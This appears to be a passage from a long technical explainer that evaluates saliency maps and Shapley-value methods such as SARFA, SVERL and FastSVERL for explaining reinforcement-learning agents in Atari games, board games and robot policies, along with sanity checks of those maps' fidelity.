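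SARFA also depends on the units of reward, because a softmax gives actions nearly equal probabilities when the gaps between their Q-values are small. Suppose the Q-values are 6.9, 6.8 and 6.7 and a perturbation reverses their order. The agent now takes a different action, yet the region's SARFA score is only 0.12, about a third of what C scored for causing a tie. Actor-critic agents, such as the A3C agents in Puri's Atari examples, don't have this problem if their logits replace the Q-values. Their policy already applies a softmax to the logits, so $\Delta p$ is the actual drop in the action's probability.

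The SARFA formula works properly only when the perturbation makes the chosen action less likely. If the agent chose to move right and removing an enemy would make that move more likely, $\Delta p$ is negative, and the harmonic mean no longer gives a score between 0 and 1. A SARFA map can therefore show what supports an action, but a researcher needs another score to find what counts against it.

One advantage of tying the score to an action is that each move in a position can have its own map. Puri and colleagues made maps for the three best moves in one chess position. The pawn on g7 stood out in the map for a queen move that protects it, but not in the maps for the other two.

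To test the formula, Puri and colleagues asked three players rated above 2200 to mark the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles. The harmonic mean matched the majority's choices better than either term alone, or the average, geometric mean or minimum of the two. Removing a piece that SARFA or the experts considered unimportant left the AUC at 0.92. The AUC is the chance that the map scores a marked piece above an unmarked one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The maps therefore match experts' ideas about why a move is good. Stockfish might find the same move for other reasons, so this agreement is weaker evidence about the program than about the puzzles. Puri and colleagues also tested whether the maps helped people solve puzzles, and Huber and colleagues later measured SARFA's fidelity on Atari agents.

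### Redundant features

SARFA still perturbs one feature at a time. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores dependencies between features and may lead to incorrect maps. Like occlusion, SARFA would therefore miss both enemies in the earlier retreating-agent example. In a numerical version, two independent features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent acts if at least one is 1. Both are currently 1, so changing either one alone doesn't change the action, and each gets a score of 0.

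Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among players, solve this by considering every combination of features. They require a characteristic function $v(C)$, which gives the result that a group $C$ achieves without the other players. With $F$ as the set of all players, the Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

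The formula is equivalent to averaging what player $i$ adds on joining when the players join one by one in a random order. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) give the example of a parliament with 100 seats, in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. Any two parties have a majority, but no single party does. A party therefore creates a majority exactly when it joins second, which happens in a third of all orders. All three parties have a Shapley value of 1/3, even though one holds only 2 seats.

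For the agent with two features, let $v(C)$ be the probability that it acts, given only the features in $C$. With one or both features known, the probability is 1. With neither known, it is 0.75, because three of the four equally likely combinations contain a 1. The first feature added therefore raises the probability by 0.25, and the second doesn't change it. Each feature comes first in half of the orderings, so each has a Shapley value of 0.125.

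These values add up to 0.25, the difference between acting for certain and the baseline of 0.75. They are small because this agent acts most of the time anyway. If each feature were 1 only a tenth of the time, the baseline would be 0.19 and each feature would get 0.405, even though the agent, the state and the decision would be the same. A Shapley value always explains a difference from some baseline, so its size means little to a reader who doesn't know the baseline.

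The argument for Shapley values is that they alone satisfy four axioms:

- Efficiency: the features' scores add up to the whole difference from the baseline.
- Linearity: if two games are combined with certain weights, the scores combine with the same weights.
- Symmetry: features that always contribute equally get equal scores.
- Nullity: a feature that never contributes gets 0.

Beechey and colleagues state that nullity follows from the other three axioms. But splitting the total equally among all features would satisfy those three and violate nullity, so all four are needed to single out the Shapley value. The axioms also don't determine which $v$ to use, and for an agent that choice matters greatly.

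### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

Beechey and colleagues separate three things a researcher might want to explain. Behaviour is the probability that the agent takes an action. Outcome is the average return the agent achieves. Prediction is an estimate of that return, such as the output of a critic. Their framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), defines a characteristic function for each.

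For behaviour, it averages the policy over all states that agree with the current one on the known features:

$$\tilde\pi_s^a(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(S,a) \mid S_C = s_C\bigr]$$

Here $s_C$ is the known features of state $s$, and the average weights each state by how often the agent visits it. For prediction, SVERL averages the value estimate over the same states. Outcome is harder to calculate because the return also depends on what happens after $s$. SVERL calculates the expected return when the agent uses the averaged policy whenever it is in $s$ and its normal policy everywhere else.

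In their main example, a self-driving car reaches two junctions on its way to a destination. The sign at the first junction shows a right arrow and a distance of 10 miles, and the sign at the second shows a left arrow and 2 miles. The car follows both arrows. It loses 1 point for every turn and earns 10 for arriving. At the first junction, turning left would lead to an equally short route. At the second, turning right would take the car off the map and end the trip. The table gives the Shapley values of the arrow. The distance on the sign has the same values, because it identifies the junction equally well.

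| Target | Quantity explained | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Probability of the turn taken | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Outcome | Expected return | 0 | +2.5 |
| Prediction | Estimated return | −0.25 | +0.25 |

The car turns right at one junction and left at the other, so with no features known, the averaged policy gives each turn a probability of 0.5. Knowing either feature raises the probability of the correct turn to 1, so the behaviour values divide the difference of 0.5 between the two features.

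In an explanation of the outcome, the features have no gain to share at the first junction, because the return is 8 whichever way the car turns. At the second junction, the correct turn earns 9 and the wrong one earns −1. Turning at random would earn 4 on average, so the features share a gain of 5.

The prediction values depend on what the sign reveals about the rest of the trip. With no features known, the best estimate is 8.5, the average of 8 and 9. Learning that the car is at the first junction lowers the estimate to 8, so each feature gets −0.25.

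The arrow at the first junction therefore causes the right turn, contributes nothing to the return and lowers the estimated return. A heat map that shows only one of these effects could easily mislead someone looking for another.

The same differences appear in games that Beechey and colleagues analysed exactly. In a small version of Mastermind, an agent has to find a hidden two-letter code made of As and Bs and loses a point for every wrong guess. It guesses AA and receives the clue that one letter is in the right place. The clue has a large positive score for both behaviour and outcome, because it rules out BB and helps the agent choose its next guess. Its score for prediction is strongly negative, because two codes are still possible and the agent can expect to lose more points than after a clue of 0, which would have left only one code.

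In a game of Minesweeper on a 4 by 4 grid with two mines, only one opened square revealed exactly where the second mine was. That square had the highest score for both behaviour and outcome. The prediction map gave positive scores to opened squares in general and negative scores to unopened ones, because positions with more open squares tend to have higher expected returns. That map reasonably explains how promising the position is, but it doesn't show which clue the agent needs.

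### Why explaining a value function does not explain performance

Before SVERL, researchers had applied Shapley values to agents mostly by running the SHAP software package on a policy or value function. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) showed that applying them to a value function cannot explain how well an agent performs, because the value function estimates the return of an agent that sees every feature. Hiding a feature from the estimate doesn't change what the agent does, so the calculation never includes the mistakes the agent would make without that feature.

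Their first counterexample is a four-square grid in which moving north is always best. The return is 8 from the two squares further from the goal and 9 from the two nearer ones. In one of the further squares, learning the vertical coordinate lowers the estimated return from 8.5 to 8, whether or not the horizontal coordinate is known, so the vertical coordinate gets −0.5. But its contribution to performance is 0, because the agent would move north and earn 8 even if it knew neither coordinate.

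The opposite error occurs in noughts and crosses. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its value function is 0 in every position. All nine squares therefore get a value score of 0, even when the opponent has two in a row and the agent must block. The outcome scores correctly highlight the opponent's two marks, because an agent that couldn't see them might lose.

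This argument also limits what a saliency map of a critic can show. Such a map highlights the parts of the frame that affect the critic's estimate, so it explains a prediction. The "good" and "bad" objects of Iyer and colleagues also explain a prediction, since they depend on a change in one estimated Q-value. SARFA, by contrast, explains behaviour. None of these methods measures an outcome, because none lets the agent continue playing with the information missing.

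Explaining the policy correctly isn't enough to explain performance either. In another grid, Beechey and colleagues found a square where the horizontal coordinate contributed more than the vertical to choosing the best action. But both contributed equally to the return, because knowing only the horizontal coordinate also made the worst action more likely. Some features have negative outcome scores. In a taxi game, knowing the destination before picking up the passenger reduced the expected return. Without the passenger's location, this knowledge made the averaged policy more likely to drive straight to the destination with an empty taxi.

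The taxi example also shows a weakness of outcome scores. The agent always knows where the passenger is, so it never drives off without one for lack of that information. The score describes an imitation of the agent that has lost some of its information. Beechey and colleagues prove that their averaged policy is the imitation with the lowest mean squared error in the action probabilities. But that criterion is a choice, and a real network with a broken sensor could behave quite differently from the averaged policy.

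Outcome scores can also be too narrow. *BXRL* (2026), which develops methods for explaining chosen patterns of behaviour, points out that a feature can be central to how the environment works and still score 0 if it doesn't help the agent make better decisions. It proposes replacing the return with any numerical measure of behaviour. If the measure were how closely a car follows others, for example, each feature would get a share of that number. This is more flexible, but somebody has to define the behaviour in advance.

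Averaging the scores over many states does not give a general explanation of behaviour. Beechey and colleagues prove that each feature's contributions to an action's probability always average to 0 when all states are weighted by how often the agent visits them. The baseline is itself an average over those states, so positive and negative differences cancel. In the road example, the arrow contributes +0.25 to the probability of turning right at the first junction and −0.25 at the second. The same cancellation happens for predictions, but not for outcomes.

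### Replacing missing features

A network needs a complete input, so calculating $v(C)$ requires substituting something for the unknown features. The simplest option is a fixed placeholder, such as a black patch in a saliency map. Beechey and colleagues object that an agent that never encountered the placeholder in training has not learned to treat it as missing information.

The other two common methods replace the missing features with values from states the agent visits. The marginal method draws these values without considering the known features. The conditional method draws them only from states that match the known features. SVERL mainly uses the conditional method, while SHAP uses the marginal one.

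For example, suppose an agent acts exactly when feature 1 is 1 and ignores feature 2. In the environment, the two features are always equal, and each value occurs half the time. Both are now 1. Under the conditional method, knowing feature 2 reveals feature 1, so either feature alone raises the probability of acting from 0.5 to 1. The two features split this 0.5 increase equally and get 0.25 each. Under the marginal method, knowing feature 2 leaves the probability at 0.5, so feature 1 gets 0.5 and feature 2 gets 0.

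The marginal answer matches what the network computes, but the method had to run the network on states in which the features differ, and no such states exist. This is harmless for a simple rule, but a trained network's responses to these off-distribution inputs may be unrelated to its decisions in actual play. Blurs and patches raise the same concern. Puri and colleagues note that perturbations can create invalid states, such as a chess position without a king or a game of Pong without a paddle.

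The conditional method avoids impossible states but can credit a feature that the network never uses. In Beechey and colleagues' road example, one car uses only the arrow on a sign, and another uses both the arrow and the distance. An explanation that accounts for how each car would act with part of the sign hidden gives the arrow 0.5 and the distance 0 for the first car, and gives both 0.25 for the second. The conditional method gives both features 0.25 for either car because the cars behave identically at both junctions, so it can't show which part of the sign a car uses.

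Beechey and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that neural networks tend to use every available feature at least a little, so a completely unused feature is rare. That is a fair point about completely unused features, but the conditional method can also give equal credit to a feature the network relies on heavily and one it barely uses. The conditional method is better for finding out what information goes with a decision in normal play, but the marginal method is better suited to finding out which of two correlated features the network depends on, provided that someone checks how strange its inputs are. In the Pong example where the opponent's paddle follows the ball, only a method that separates the two can show which one the agent responds to.

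A third possibility is to train an agent from the start to cope with missing features. Wäldchen and colleagues did this in 2022 but limited how many features could be missing, to keep training stable. Beechey and colleagues object that some features matter only when enough others are missing. The agent with two redundant features is an example, because hiding just one never changes its action. Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSURE*, use a single network both to choose actions and to calculate Shapley values with any subset of features visible. They also explain how uncertain the return is, separating uncertainty due to missing features from randomness in the environment. This improved the accuracy of the explanations in noughts and crosses and Minesweeper, where they could calculate the exact answers. Like an attention layer, the network has to be part of the agent from the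 beginning.

### The cost of considering every combination

With $n$ features, there are $2^n$ combinations, and each value of $v(C)$ can require an average over all states. Minesweeper on a 4 by 4 grid has 16 features and about 175,000 states, so one explanation calculated without shortcuts involves 65,536 combinations and more than 11 billion terms. Beechey and colleagues describe this game as the limit of what they could calculate exactly. For the 28,224 pixel values that a DQN receives, the number of combinations has 8,497 digits.

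Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to estimate the answers instead. Their method, FastSVERL, first trains a network to predict the agent's action probabilities from states with randomly hidden features. Several states can look the same once features are hidden, so the network that minimises the squared error predicts their average, which is exactly the characteristic function for behaviour. A second network then outputs a score $\hat\phi_i$ for each feature. Training minimises the expected value of

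$$\Bigl|\,\tilde\pi_s^a(C) - \tilde\pi_s^a(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in C} \hat\phi_i\,\Bigr|^2$$

so that the scores of any group of features add up to the effect of knowing that group. A final correction divides any remaining error equally among the features, which restores efficiency. Once trained, the second network gives all the scores for a state in one forward pass.

To explain outcomes, FastSVERL needs another network that estimates the return for every combination of state and hidden features. In a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, all of these networks reached a mean squared error below 0.01. An error of 0.01 would still matter, because it corresponds to a typical deviation of 0.1, close to the 0.125 that each redundant feature received above. Accuracy also declined when one network learned from another network's estimates instead of exact values.

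Beechey and Şimşek then trained the behaviour networks on versions of Mastermind with up to 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Training took hardly any more steps, roughly 1.2 million for the first network and 0.75 million for the second. Nobody can calculate exact Shapley values for games this large, so these runs show only that training converges. If the first network is wrong, the second can reproduce its errors perfectly. A variant replaces the first network with the policy's output for one randomly drawn matching state. In the small game, this variant halved the training time and was about as accurate as training on exact values.

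FastSVERL works with features that already have a meaning, such as a clue in Mastermind. For Atari screens, *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) uses an image-processing network to compress the four stacked frames into 16 numbers, then calculates Shapley values for those numbers. Its A2C agent for Ms. Pac-Man always took the same action in the recorded games, and the Shapley values were close to 0, as they should be in an explanation of behaviour, because information can't change the choice of an agent that always acts the same way. A map of the agent's value function could still have highlighted ghosts and pellets.

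Compressing the screen to 16 numbers makes the number of combinations manageable, but those numbers have no obvious meaning. A person learns nothing about the game from "feature 7 contributed most". To turn such a score into a heat map, a researcher has to find out which pixels determine feature 7, which again means choosing between gradients, blurs and patches.

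## What have saliency maps shown about trained agents?

The best evidence that a saliency map can reveal what an agent relies on comes from an experiment by Greydanus and colleagues. They took a strong "expert" agent for each of Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. At the top of every frame they added one "hint pixel" per action and lit up the one for the expert's most probable action. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's choices from these frames, which an agent could do by copying the hint and ignoring the game. Control agents had the same training, but their hint pixels took random values, so they had to use the game itself.

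Training stopped after 3 million frames, when every agent's average score matched or exceeded the human baseline. Greydanus and colleagues could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games. The maps of agents with real hints highlighted the hint pixels. In some frames they also highlighted the ball, so some students in a survey named the ball as these agents' main source of information.

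This result is strong because the control agents show that the method doesn't highlight the top of the screen for every agent. But the test was easy, because the hints stayed in one place, away from the game, and revealed the expert's choice. An agent that relies on the wrong thing in ordinary play is more likely to use a moving object that also matters for other reasons, such as the opponent's paddle. Greydanus and colleagues judged the maps by eye, so the experiment doesn't provide an error rate. They also don't report giving the agents false hints, which would have shown directly how much the agents' play depended on the hints.

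### Reading strategies from maps

For ordinary agents, nobody knew in advance what the saliency maps should show. Greydanus and colleagues watched saliency videos of their agents and noted the strategies that stood out.

Their Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, they thought the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. But as the ball approached, the saliency map highlighted little except the agent's own paddle. After the shot, it highlighted only the ball. They concluded that the agent was exploiting a deterministic game with a precise series of moves, and that it had overfitted to this opponent.

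Memory could explain the first map equally well, because the agent may know from earlier frames where the ball is going. An agent that tracks the ball in memory might cope with a new opponent, while one that replays a fixed series of moves would not. Deflecting the ball in mid-flight would distinguish these two kinds of agent. Greydanus and colleagues' explanation of the second map also has a gap. They say that the paddles are irrelevant after the shot because neither can change the outcome, but then the ball is also irrelevant to the choice of action, although it still matters for predicting the reward.

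Researchers used saliency maps to study whether a Space Invaders agent sprayed shots at dense groups of aliens or picked individual targets. The actor's map highlighted one alien before the agent shot at it, and the critic's map highlighted the same alien just before the points arrived. They concluded that the agent aims at individual aliens. However, an alien in the line of fire may also threaten the ship, so an agent trying to dodge could produce a similar map. Removing the highlighted alien and checking whether the agent still fires would help separate the two explanations.

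Strong Breakout agents often dig a tunnel through the brick wall so that the ball bounces around above it and scores many points. Greydanus and colleagues expected possible tunnel sites to stand out from early in the game. Instead, the critic's map was fairly inactive, then 20 frames later highlighted the far left of the wall and kept highlighting it for another 70 frames. They described this as the agent entering a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. The highlight came from the critic, so it is evidence about predicted reward. The critic may have expected more points once a tunnel was likely, without any change in how the actor chose its moves. Atrey and colleagues later tested the tunneling claim experimentally.

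Greydanus and colleagues also made saliency maps of weaker agents. Several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents seemed to track the corridors, which change appearance as Pac-Man eats the dots, but neither the ghosts nor Pac-Man herself. This led the researchers to check the rewards, and they found that the agent received zero when a ghost caught it. Anyone can verify this in the game, but it is less certain that the zero reward caused the agent to ignore ghosts, because an agent that is caught can still lose the reward from dots it would have eaten later. Training another agent with a penalty for being caught would test that explanation. In Frostbite, the map highlighted the goal at the top of the screen instead of the platform the agent needed to reach, and in Enduro it highlighted distant mountains instead of a car to avoid. The researchers interpreted both as distractions, but did not test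 this with an experiment either.

Researchers still interpret maps in this way. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) uses saliency maps to divide an agent's flight into phases, such as avoiding a no-fly zone and approaching the target. It says high saliency for the target reflects the agent's "precision and intent". High saliency shows that the agent's output is sensitive to the target's position, but an agent that steered badly could be just as sensitive.

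### Comparison with human gaze

In a larger study, *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how closely agents' saliency maps matched the gaze of expert players, instead of interpreting maps individually. The experts played almost frame by frame, so they had time to look carefully. Agents get into situations that experts avoid, so Guo and colleagues trained a network on the eye-tracking data to predict where a person would look in any frame. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.562 with real gaze on recordings held back from training.

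Guo and colleagues studied agents trained on six Atari games with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common actor-critic algorithm. They made blur maps for 100 frames per game and called them the agent's "attention", although these agents have no attention layers. Training raised the average correlation between the maps and predicted human gaze from 0.170 to 0.320. After training, predicted gaze accounted for only about 10% of the variation in the maps (0.320 squared). The untrained networks probably scored above zero because they already responded to conspicuous objects.

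Similarity to human gaze also rose with the game score during training, with an average correlation of 0.813. Guo and colleagues conclude that small changes in similarity reliably predict changes in performance. But score and similarity both increase during training, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other. Their comparison with other algorithms is more informative because it covers different trained agents. Across DQN, A2C and four others, agents with more human-like maps tended to score higher, with an average correlation of 0.631 excluding Montezuma's Revenge, where most of the algorithms scored zero.

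Guo and colleagues also varied the discount factor, which likely affects the maps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward 100 steps away counts for almost nothing, while with $\gamma = 0.9999$ it keeps 99% of its value. In Breakout, the map for $\gamma = 0.9$ mainly highlighted the ball, and the map for $\gamma = 0.9999$ highlighted the number of lives left. In Seaquest, the map for $\gamma = 0.9$ highlighted an approaching enemy, while the map for the usual 0.99 highlighted the oxygen bar. The agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ scored 15% more. These results are stronger evidence than an interpretation of a single agent's map, because the change in training explains how the maps differ. They don't establish that the different focus caused the higher score, since the discount factor affects everything the agent learns.

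To find out why agents fail, Guo and colleagues examined frames just before an agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps were less human-like than usual, which they interpreted as a failure to notice the right objects. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps were more human-like, so they concluded that the agents noticed the right objects but chose badly. In one example, the map highlighted a ghost and the agent ran into it anyway. Greydanus and colleagues studied a different agent, so the findings don't conflict, but they show that hitting a ghost doesn't mean the agent failed to detect it.

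The Ms. Pac-Man result may have a simpler explanation. Just before a ghost catches Pac-Man, the two are next to each other, so a blur centred on one also covers the other. A map could then look more human-like even if the agent responded only to Pac-Man.

Human gaze is also an imperfect standard for what an agent should use. Guo and colleagues point out that people remember the number of lives and rarely look at it, and an agent may do well by using pixels that no person needs. They recommend using the maps to form hypotheses and then changing the game to test them. *CR-Eyes* (2026), a model of how players visually sample Atari games, also differed systematically from the human data, in which people mostly looked at the centre of the screen.

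### Following attention through training

In November 2025, Beylier and colleagues combined measurements with tests of behaviour. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. The algorithms were A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a version of DQN that predicts a distribution of returns. For each agent, they calculated each labelled object's share of the relevance. They calculated these shares on the same frames throughout training, so any change had to come from the network.

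In Breakout, the shares of the bricks and the score display first fell for all four algorithms, while those of the ball and paddle rose. This happened before the agents' scores noticeably improved. Later, the bricks' share returned to about 60% for DQN and QR-DQN but stayed near 20% for A2C and PPO. Comparing scores alone would not have revealed this difference, because QR-DQN scored around 400 points, about the same as A2C and PPO. Beylier and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the replay buffer, a store of past experience from which DQN and QR-DQN learn repeatedly.

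If the maps were right, changing the bricks should harm DQN and QR-DQN most. Beylier and colleagues recoloured them and measured the relative change in reward:

$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{perturbed}} - r_{\text{unaltered}}}{r_{\text{unaltered}}}$$

A fall from 400 points to 20, for example, gives −0.95. This value approached −1 for DQN and QR-DQN during training but stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any algorithm, so DQN and QR-DQN were not simply sensitive to any change of colour.

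This is the best-supported finding about agents in which researchers had not planted a known answer, because the experiment found the difference in behaviour that the maps implied. However, the finding concerns the colour of the bricks, and an agent could ignore colour but still depend on which bricks remain. Three other saliency methods also showed the heavy reliance on bricks, so the pattern is unlikely to come from relevance propagation alone.

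The profiles differed between algorithms in all four games. Their separation ranged from 0.80 in Pong to 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Each result had a p-value of 0.01, the lowest possible with the 99 random reshufflings that Beylier and colleagues used.

They then built versions of Pong to test the effect of rewards. In one version, a second ball never affected the reward. In another, the agent earned a reward whenever it hit the second ball with its paddle. A2C agents trained with the useless ball focused mainly on the first ball, while those trained with the rewarding second ball focused mainly on that one. The separation between the two groups was 0.97. In 100 trials per agent, each agent could reach only one of the balls, and the agents usually chose the type with the larger share in their profiles. Swapping the balls' colours didn't change the preference.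 The profiles of agents trained with the useless ball still showed some attention to it, and these agents did sometimes go for it, even though hitting it earned them nothing.

The last case was less conclusive. A simulated arm had to press one of four buttons using vision and proprioception, which is information about the arm's own position and forces. Agents relied more on proprioception, perhaps because the buttons never moved. When Beylier and colleagues trained agents with moving buttons, the buttons' share of the relevance was significantly higher (p = 0.009). But those agents averaged a score of −4.5, compared with 76.4 for agents with fixed buttons, so they had barely learned the task. This difference in relevance therefore does not establish that the original agents had overfitted to fixed positions. Testing the original agents with moved buttons would check that directly.

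### Robots that follow instructions

Much recent work applies these methods to vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. These policies learn mostly from recorded demonstrations rather than from rewards, but interpreting their maps raises the same problems.

*Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models* (2025) examined failures of the robot policy OpenVLA. When the instruction was to move a blue plastic bottle, the saliency map highlighted a coke can that had appeared often in training. The paper concludes that the policy relies on irrelevant features. However, the maps cover only failures. If the can is also highlighted when the robot succeeds, it doesn't explain the failures well.

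*Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (2026) combines attention maps with counts of what a robot did when packing groceries. After further training on the robot, a policy that had started from standard demonstrations dropped or knocked over the hand soap in 12 of 20 trials. In 6 of those 12, it then packed chewing gum, which it had not been asked to pack. A policy that had started from the paper's own type of training data never packed the wrong item in 20 trials. This policy's attention from the words naming the item fell on that item, while the first policy's was spread out or fell elsewhere. The counts establish that the policies behaved differently, but because the policies learned from different data, the maps alone cannot show that misplaced attention caused the errors.

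Attention on the right object may not be enough either. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenVLA and another policy, π0.5, focus on relevant parts of the scene but often ignore small changes in the instruction's meaning. The researchers also blocked attention to the images or the text while the policies generated actions. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts in four sets of simulated tasks.

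| Policy | Blocked input | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | None | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| π0.5 | Text | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| π0.5 | Images | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA | None | 58.0 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| OpenVLA | Text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA | Images | 1.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 |

On three of the four sets, π0.5 did just as well without access to the text at this stage. The instruction could still have an indirect effect, because the network had already combined text and images at an earlier stage. Blocking attention at both stages reduced success on the Goal tasks to 10.5%.

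*IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) measures how missing information affects a robot's final success, whereas most saliency maps measure only the immediate response. Kim and Park divide a successful run into phases where the robot's movements change. They then replace one type of input during chosen phases, for example by giving the robot an average image instead of its wrist-camera view, and let it continue to the end of the task. They use Shapley values to divide credit for the final success among the combinations of phase and input. In 25 of 30 simulated tasks, the most important type of input changed between phases, which an average over the whole run would hide. The method identified information critical to success more faithfully than a comparison method based on immediate changes in action. In some cases the robot lost an input early on and still succeeded without returning to its original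 path, so a large change in movement can matter little for the outcome. The method scores whole inputs, such as a camera, so it can't show which object in the image mattered.

Some researchers now state the limits of their maps. *SLIM-0.5B* (2026) presents attention maps of a robot policy as a qualitative diagnostic and says they are not a causal attribution.

### Using saliency to train agents

Saliency maps can also help to train agents, but better performance is only indirect evidence that the maps explain anything. Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, penalise an agent when its Q-value changes after they hide all but the most salient pixels. They also train its image-processing layers to predict the saliency map from an altered frame. On control tasks where videos replaced the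 background, ground and shadows, their agents averaged 748 points, compared with 468 for the next best method. Either technique alone gave about half of the full method's score. The maps also became sharper, as one would expect from penalising the use of other pixels. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar benefit for agents that train without rewards. On four walking-robot tasks, adding saliency-masked images raised the average score from 341 to 439, but doubling the weight of those images in training lowered it to 396. These gains may come partly from hiding distracting pixels or making the training images more varied, neither of which requires the map to explain the agent's decisions accurately. Comparing the masks with random ones of the same size would show how much the choice of pixels matters,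 but even a clear advantage could mean only that the maps pick out useful parts of the scene, whether or not the original agent relied on them.

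## Do saliency maps match what the network computes?

Nobody knows in advance which pixels a trained network uses, so researchers have no correct answer to check a saliency map against and test its fidelity indirectly. In a parameter randomisation test, they replace the network's learned parameters with random values and check whether the map changes. In an insertion test, they leave the network intact and check whether the highlighted pixels are enough to restore its output.

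### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) developed parameter randomisation as a test of saliency maps for image classifiers. They replaced the output layer's learned weights with random numbers and made a new map of the same image. They then randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until no learned weights remained. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others unchanged. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change substantially when the weights are randomised.

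Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same on every network and dataset, even when all the weights were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without training. A map that outlines the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man could therefore look like a good explanation of an agent's move while showing only where the ghosts are.

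The result can depend on how researchers compare the maps. In the small network from the earlier example, the Q-value is twice the first hidden unit minus the second, and the gradients are −1 for pixel A and 6 for pixel B. Swapping the two output weights changes the gradients to 5 and −6. B still ranks first by absolute value, but A now ranks first when the signs are included. Adebayo and colleagues found a similar discrepancy for integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The outline of a bird remained visible after they randomised several groups of layers, although the correlation between the signed maps dropped to zero almost immediately.

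"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" trained classifiers on shuffled labels. A network can memorise such labels but can't learn anything general from them. Guided backpropagation on a network trained this way still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. Reinforcement-learning agents have no labels to shuffle, so the closest equivalent would be to train an agent on scrambled rewards.

Failing a parameter randomisation test is more informative than passing one. A method that drew new random noise each time would pass, although its maps would explain nothing. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that random elements in a map can improve its test result. It also shows that some patterns of activity in a network survive when the upper layers are randomised, so even a correct map may still look partly the same. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations,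 and How to Tackle it* (2023) warns that randomisation may not disrupt a model enough to change a correct explanation. A map that barely changes when every layer is random is still strong evidence against a method, but moderate similarity after partial randomisation is hard to interpret.

### Why the blur score missed the output layer

Huber, Limmer and André applied both tests to game-playing agents in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021, revised 2022). They trained one DQN agent for each of four games (Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout) and compared five saliency methods: occlusion, the local blur of Greydanus and colleagues, SARFA, RISE and LIME.

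The randomisation test used 1,000 states per game and three measures of similarity. Most methods depended on the learned weights about as much as the best gradient methods that Adebayo and colleagues had tested. LIME maps stayed similar after randomisation on the measure that compares edges, probably because LIME uses the same superpixels before and after, so the boundaries between them stay in place.

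More seriously, the local blur's maps changed relatively little when Huber and colleagues randomised the output layer, which turns the network's internal features into a Q-value for each action. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference. Scoring only the chosen action, as occlusion does, made the maps depend much more on the output layer.

An invented example shows how the original formula can miss a change in that layer. Suppose the last hidden layer has two units and the agent chooses action 1. Blurring region X lowers both units by 2, and blurring region Y lowers only the first unit, by 1. The table gives the scores of both regions before and after scrambling the output weights.

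| Output layer | Weights for action 1 | Weights for action 2 | Half the squared change in both Q-values | Drop in action 1's Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 1, −1 | 1, 1 | X: 8, Y: 1 | X: 0, Y: 1 |
| Scrambled | 1, 1 | −1, 1 | X: 8, Y: 1 | X: 4, Y: 1 |

The squared score is the same in both rows. Region X disturbs the hidden units more, and squared changes in different actions can't cancel out. The drop in action 1's Q-value depends on that action's own weights, so scrambling them reverses the ranking. Real weights would rarely give such an exact match, but the example fits Huber and colleagues' view that the original formula measures a general disturbance of the output layer.

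Greydanus and colleagues designed their score for the logits of actor-critic agents, so the problem may be larger or smaller for those agents than for a DQN. The benchmark's insertion results don't include the corrected version. The corrected maps depend more on what the network learned, but nobody has shown in this benchmark that they rank the pixels better.

### Restoring pixels in order of importance

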